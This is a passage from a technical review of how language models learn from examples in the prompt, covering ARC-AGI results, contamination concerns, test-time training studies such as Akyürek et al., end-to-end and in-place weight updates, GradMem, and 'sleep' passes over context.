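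On GPT-6-Luna, however, most of the improvement came from instructions that were the same for every task, such as to include every item that qualifies. The model could evidently find and use the information but often did not do so thoroughly unless told to.

### ARC-AGI and learning by exploring

ARC-AGI comes closest to a pure test of learning from a few examples. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the unwritten rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though not necessarily the same people each time.

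Prompted models have now reached this level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 as of November 17, 2026. Several models from Anthropic and Google are also above 90% on both. Some systems built for ARC-AGI update their weights on each puzzle, but these scores show that a strong model does not need to.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with small games that have no instructions. The model has to try actions, observe the results, and work out both the rules and the goal. Success on the earlier puzzles did not guarantee success on the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%.

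A model's performance depends heavily on what it can keep in its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well the set-up preserved what the model had learned and worked out.

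This test also measures how much experience a learner needs. For each level, ARC Prize counted the actions taken by people who completed it and used the median as a baseline. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and in most real settings a mistake has worse consequences than one extra move. The results also suggest that newer models might not repeat the failures on hidden grids, since those tests used models from 2025 and the newer ones can evidently infer how a small world works and plan in it.

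### How new the tasks are

None of these tests can establish that a task is entirely new to a model, because the companies that make the strongest models do not publish their training data. Removing the context, as Dou and colleagues did, shows that a model has not memorised the answers, but not that the skill is new. A fictional country's laws still involve courts, precedents and exceptions, and a model trained on thousands of real judgments can apply them.

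This becomes harder to judge once test material is published. The Kalamang grammar has been available online since 2022, so later models may have read it before it appeared in their prompts. Many texts describe tests with invented words such as "wug", which go back to a 1958 study of children. Developers can use ARC-AGI's public puzzles to train models on similar ones, even if the test puzzles stay private. In late 2025, ARC's organisers noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned about the format in training, but this does not show that it had seen the answers.

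Researchers can check more directly when a model's training data is public, as OLMo's is, by searching that data for a test's words and sentences. But a search finds copies more easily than it finds similar rules. The data probably doesn't contain the office's rule in the staff's own terms, but many documents describe firms that answer clients before colleagues. A model that sorts the sixth message correctly may have learned the rule from the five examples, or may have needed them only to recognise a habit described many times in its training data.

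## Combining prompts with weight updates

A developer can put examples in a model's prompt and also use them to update its weights. *Test-time training* updates weights on the examples or context supplied with a request, and in few-shot learning the examples usually stay in the prompt as well. Comparing accuracy with and without the update therefore tests how well prompting uses the examples. If the five office messages are already in the prompt, training on them adds no information about the staff's rule. If accuracy still improves, the forward pass had left information unused, which Chlon and Huang would count as decoding loss. The test is less clear when training also uses extra labelled examples or a developer's knowledge of the task.

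### Training on the demonstrations

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used this procedure for a task with K demonstrations:

1. Take out one demonstration and treat it as a query, with the other K − 1 as its prompt. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gives K practice tasks.
2. Repeat the practice tasks with the demonstrations in different orders.
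3. Add altered copies if the task allows it. For ARC's puzzles, the program rotates, flips or recolours every grid in a puzzle in the same way.
4. Take a small number of gradient steps on the practice tasks, changing only a LoRA adapter and leaving the model's own weights fixed.
5. Put all K demonstrations and the real query in the prompt, and answer with the adapter in place.

The five labelled office messages would give five practice tasks, each with four demonstrations. The demonstrations can appear in 24 different orders, which makes 120 different training prompts in total. Rotation and recolouring have no obvious equivalent for messages.

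The practice tasks have the same form as those used for in-context tuning, but they all come from a single support set. The gradient steps therefore train the model to use this particular prompt and to give the right answers.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language and reasoning tasks, provides the cleaner test because it involved no altered copies. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with ten demonstrations in its prompt. After training on the same ten, it scored 57.8%. These are averages over five random choices of demonstrations, with standard errors of about 0.2 points, so the extra 7.3 points are not due to chance. With prompting alone, the model evidently missed much of what it could have learned from the ten examples.

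The gain on ARC was larger but is harder to interpret. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on synthetic puzzles. With demonstrations in its prompt, the model then solved 18.3% of the 400 public validation puzzles. Test-time training raised this to 47.1%, but that figure also reflects a vote among the model's answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle. The altered copies also give the model information that the demonstrations alone do not, namely that a puzzle's rule still holds after rotation.

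Test-time training reached 53.0% with a stronger fine-tuned model from another group, and about 62% when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, which is above the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a separate hidden set of puzzles. Prompted models have since passed 95% on the same kind of puzzle, so test-time training is no longer necessary for high scores.

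### Which parts of the procedure matter

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The ARC column shows how many of 80 puzzles a model with 1 billion weights solved.

| Version | ARC | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | about 5 | 50.5% |
| Full method | 29 | 57.8% |
| Training on single examples, with no demonstrations in the training prompts | 18 | 51.5% |
| No altered copies | 13 | not applicable |
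| No reordering of demonstrations | not reported | 55.7% |
| Loss on the held-out answer only | 26 | 54.4% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | above 57.8% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, training on single examples, as ordinary fine-tuning does, improved on prompting by only one point. Most of the benefit there came from training with demonstrations in the prompt. On ARC, the altered copies mattered most, which supports the suspicion that much of the gain came from the developers' own knowledge of the puzzles.

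A shared adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard and hurt on ARC. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks have different written instructions, so the model can tell them apart, whereas all ARC puzzles look alike and their gradients may conflict. The shared adapter also learned from 270 examples instead of ten, so its result is weaker evidence about few-shot learning.

The gains on BIG-Bench Hard were uneven. Twelve of the 27 tasks improved by at least two points, nine of them by at least five. Thirteen changed by less than two points, including logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and sorting words. Two got worse, including evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not (true and false)", where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

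The largest gains were in closing brackets correctly, spotting humorous changes to names, recommending films and ordering adjectives. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that test-time training helps with unfamiliar patterns but does little for step-by-step computation. The Boolean expressions result fits this, but tracking seven objects as people swap them also takes several steps, and that task improved by at least five points. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the tests don't show whether training would still help a model that reasons first.

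Training also takes time. On one graphics card, 100 ARC puzzles took about 12 hours, or seven minutes each.

### When one update can shorten the prompt

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, worked out how much a single gradient step helps in a simple case. Their model is one linear attention layer, pretrained on random linear tasks with d inputs. The prompt contains n examples of a new task, and the gradient step uses k further labelled examples of it as practice queries. With no noise, the best step size and large n and d, the error is about

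d/(n + d) − (k/(k + d))·(d/(n + d))³

as a share of the signal's variance. The first term is the error of prompting alone, and the second is the reduction due to the step. The reduction falls with the cube of d/(n + d), so the step helps most when the prompt is short.

Gozeten and colleagues also applied the step to a layer that starts at zero and so has no pretraining. With d = 1,000 and n = 500, the errors are:

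| Examples used for the step (k) | Pretrained start | Start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Pretraining helps when k is below about 900 and hurts above that. The step can make only a rank-one change to the layer's weight matrix. Starting from zero, this is enough to store a single linear task. But the pretrained matrix also passes on random variation in the demonstrations along all d directions, which a rank-one change cannot cancel. A small GPT-2-style transformer showed the same reversal on tasks unlike its training tasks.

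The reversal point depends on how well pretraining covered the new task. If the task lies along a direction that no pretraining task used, starting from zero is better for every k. If pretraining concentrated on exactly that direction, the pretrained start is always better. Weight updates can therefore learn a feature that pretraining missed, as the theorems about shared representations suggested, but pretraining doesn't help them learn it.

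The k examples are separate from those in the prompt, so training on them shortens the prompt but doesn't reduce the amount of labelled data needed. The same is true of the experiment with TabPFN, the transformer for tables. After training at test time, the model did almost as well with 200 rows in its context as the original did with 1,000. Gozeten and colleagues describe this as needing up to five times fewer samples, but the training used 1,000 labelled rows. The practical benefit is faster prediction, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of rows.

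### A bi-level objective in language-model pretraining

In both of these studies, pretraining had not prepared the weights for updates at test time. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, added that preparation, which makes their method a form of bi-level meta-learning. Their model reads a long text in batches of about 1,000 tokens and trains on each batch after predicting it:

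Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η·(average gradient of the next-token loss on batch i)

In the inner loop, the model trains on the text one batch at a time. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights W₀ to minimise the average next-token loss over the whole text. The loss on batch i is computed with Wᵢ₋₁, the weights from before the model trained on that batch, so each batch serves first as a query set and then as a support set. As in MAML, the outer gradient passes back through the inner-loop updates.

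In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a transformer, so that it could retain information about earlier tokens only through weight updates. The updates barely helped after ordinary pretraining, but when an outer loop trained the starting weights for these updates, the model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

The full-size model still uses attention, but each token can attend only to the previous 8,000 tokens. The updates change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, because updating the attention layers made the outer loop unstable. Each layer in that last quarter also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

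With 3 billion weights and 164 billion training tokens, the model had a slightly lower loss than a full-attention transformer at every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Two leading recurrent designs fell behind at the longer lengths. At 128,000 tokens, the model processed its context 2.7 times as fast as the transformer.

Most of its lead came from early tokens, including those before the first update. Tandon and colleagues explain that the starting weights only have to suit the next batch, since later updates will prepare the model for later text. Near the end of a long text, the two models were almost equal. The result therefore shows that updates can replace attention to distant text when predicting tokens, but it is little evidence that updates make better use of that text.

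Weight updates cannot replace full attention for recalling details. In one test, models had to find a pass key hidden in a long text. A model with full attention found it at least 99% of the time at every length. The model with weight updates found it 46% of the time in 16,000 tokens, 24% in 32,000 and 6% in 128,000. These figures are close to the share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers, so this model probably found the key only when the key was still within its attention window.

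One version of the combination test used a smaller model and texts of 8,000 tokens, which fit entirely in its attention window. The weight updates still lowered the loss by about 0.02. This suggests that attention alone had not made full use of the text, although some of the improvement may have come from the better starting weights.

The main drawback is slow training. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as for a full-attention transformer. The standard fast implementation of attention cannot compute gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary pretrained model to shorten training, but they had not yet tried it.

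The method differs from MAML mainly in where its training problems come from. MAML's inner loop learns from a complete small dataset, so the outer loop needs a large collection of datasets. This method can use any long text and doesn't require anyone to design tasks or divide them into support and query sets.

However, predicting a long text differs from learning a task from a few examples. A model can get better at predicting a novel by picking up its characters' names and style, without learning a new rule for mapping inputs to answers. The first weight update also comes only after about 1,000 tokens. The five office messages take up fewer than 100, so the model would answer using only its starting weights and attention.

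### What to store, and where

Other methods from 2026 store different things in different places:

| Method | What it stores | Where | Work at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | Whatever helps predict the text | MLPs in the last quarter of the layers | Gradient steps through those layers |
| In-place test-time training | Links from each token to what follows it | The last matrix of selected MLPs | Adding up products of vectors |
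| GradMem | What the model needs to reproduce the text | A few memory vectors in the input | Gradient steps on those vectors |
| Adapter-generating network | Whatever its training rewarded | An adapter for another model | One forward pass |

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for existing models. For each token, the method multiplies a vector that represents the following text by the activations entering the MLP's last matrix. It sums these products over a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens and adds the result to the matrix. If a chunk contains "Okafor", the updated matrix makes "for" more likely after "Oka". An induction head does the same through attention. Earlier methods stored a representation of the current token instead, so the matrix would respond to "Oka" with "Oka", which doesn't help with prediction.

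Feng and colleagues continued training Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion tokens, with and without the updates. They compared the two versions on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that require finding and tracking information in long texts. The updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but made little difference at 4,000.

A later comparison by Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, was less favourable. On the four models tested, the method averaged 1.7 to 8.5 points below the released versions on RULER. Most of that loss probably came from the continued training, which used at most 2 billion tokens. Three of the four models lost 4 to 8 points from the same training without in-place updates. Adding the updates raised one model's score by 1.8 points and slightly lowered the other three.

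Ouyang and colleagues' own method, which stores the model's internal state at the next token, beat the released versions by 2.9 to 4.1 points. It was much less useful for learning from examples. On 43 in-context learning questions from LongBench-v2, a benchmark of long documents, one model got one more question right than before and the other got one fewer.

*GradMem* leaves the model's weights fixed. Its inner loop adjusts the memory vectors so that the model can reproduce a text from them, and the outer loop trains the model and the starting vectors to answer questions after the text is removed. In the main test, the text was a list of random pairs, and the model had to give the second half of a pair when shown the first. With eight memory vectors and five gradient steps, the model correctly answered 88% of questions about 96 pairs. It answered 13% when a forward pass wrote the eight vectors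 instead, and rereading a list several times brought little or inconsistent improvement.

MAML's second derivatives were essential here. With eight pairs and one gradient step, accuracy was 99.7% with them and 12.9% without them, a far larger difference than on MiniImagenet. On questions about single sentences from encyclopedia articles, the method scored 54.9%, compared with 42.6% for the forward-pass version and 64.2% for a model that could still read the sentence. A text that fits in the prompt is therefore better left there. The stored vectors are useful mainly when many questions are about one long text.

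A network that reads a document and outputs an adapter needs no gradient steps at test time. The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s, in which a slowly learning network sets the weights of a second one. Such a network can convert a document quickly, but like the forward-pass version of GradMem, it gets no signal about what it failed to store. The tests with random pairs suggest that this could be a serious disadvantage when exact details matter, though they did not involve adapters.

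An *agent*, a model that acts over many steps, can also update its weights as it works. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter every five steps on text from the agent's current attempt. A stuck agent repeats itself, and training on the repetition can make it more stuck, so they made repeated phrases count less in training. On simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 9-billion-weight model, but only from 1.9% to 4.8% for a 4-billion-weight model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the updates mainly help a model keep using abilities it already has.

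### Extra passes over the context

Test-time training gives a model both new weights and more computation on its examples. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what the extra computation can do on its own. The model reads 256 tokens in the usual way, then "sleeps" by running the same tokens through its layers one or three more times. Each extra pass revises the stored keys and values, the part of the activations that later tokens can attend to. A learned gate controls how much of the old version to keep. The weights stay fixed throughout.

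During a sleep, every token in the window can also use information from the tokens after it, so the activations for an earlier demonstration can depend on a later one. The extra passes also allow more sequential operations than a single forward pass can perform.

The training loss covers only the model's first-pass predictions. A sleep cannot change the predictions for the tokens it revises, so it can lower the loss only by improving predictions of later text. Backpropagation runs through all the passes, and the model learns to prepare its stored context for that later text. The method has no inner loss and takes no gradient step at test time, so it is closer to black-box meta-learning than to MAML.

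Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights and tested them on code from 13 software projects begun in 2025, after the training data was released. With one extra pass, a model needed roughly 7,800 tokens of preceding code to match the loss that an ordinary model of almost the same size reached with about 16,000, a 2.10-fold reduction. With three extra passes, it needed roughly 6,900, a 2.39-fold reduction. The loss dropped most sharply just after each sleep, which is good evidence that the extra passes caused the improvement.

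Mittal and colleagues also found that repeated passes help, but each of their passes could bring in new examples. Here, the extra passes go over the same tokens, so the model must be recovering some of the information that a single forward pass leaves unused, without changing any weights.

The models with sleep also learned better from demonstrations than the ordinary model. On tasks such as reversing words or removing symbols, the ordinary model often stopped improving after a certain number of demonstrations, while the models with sleep kept improving. The models with sleep were also better at classifying film reviews with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". Three extra passes did not always produce better results than one.

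In the first 256 tokens, before any extra pass, the models that used sleep made worse predictions than the ordinary one, perhaps because they had learned to rely less on knowledge in their weights. A prompt with only the five office messages would fit within those 256 tokens.

A model with three extra passes also needs about four times as much computation to train and takes about four times as long to read a prompt, though it then writes its answer only about 8% more slowly. Lee and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, but not with the same amount of computation, so a larger ordinary model trained with equal computation might have done as well.
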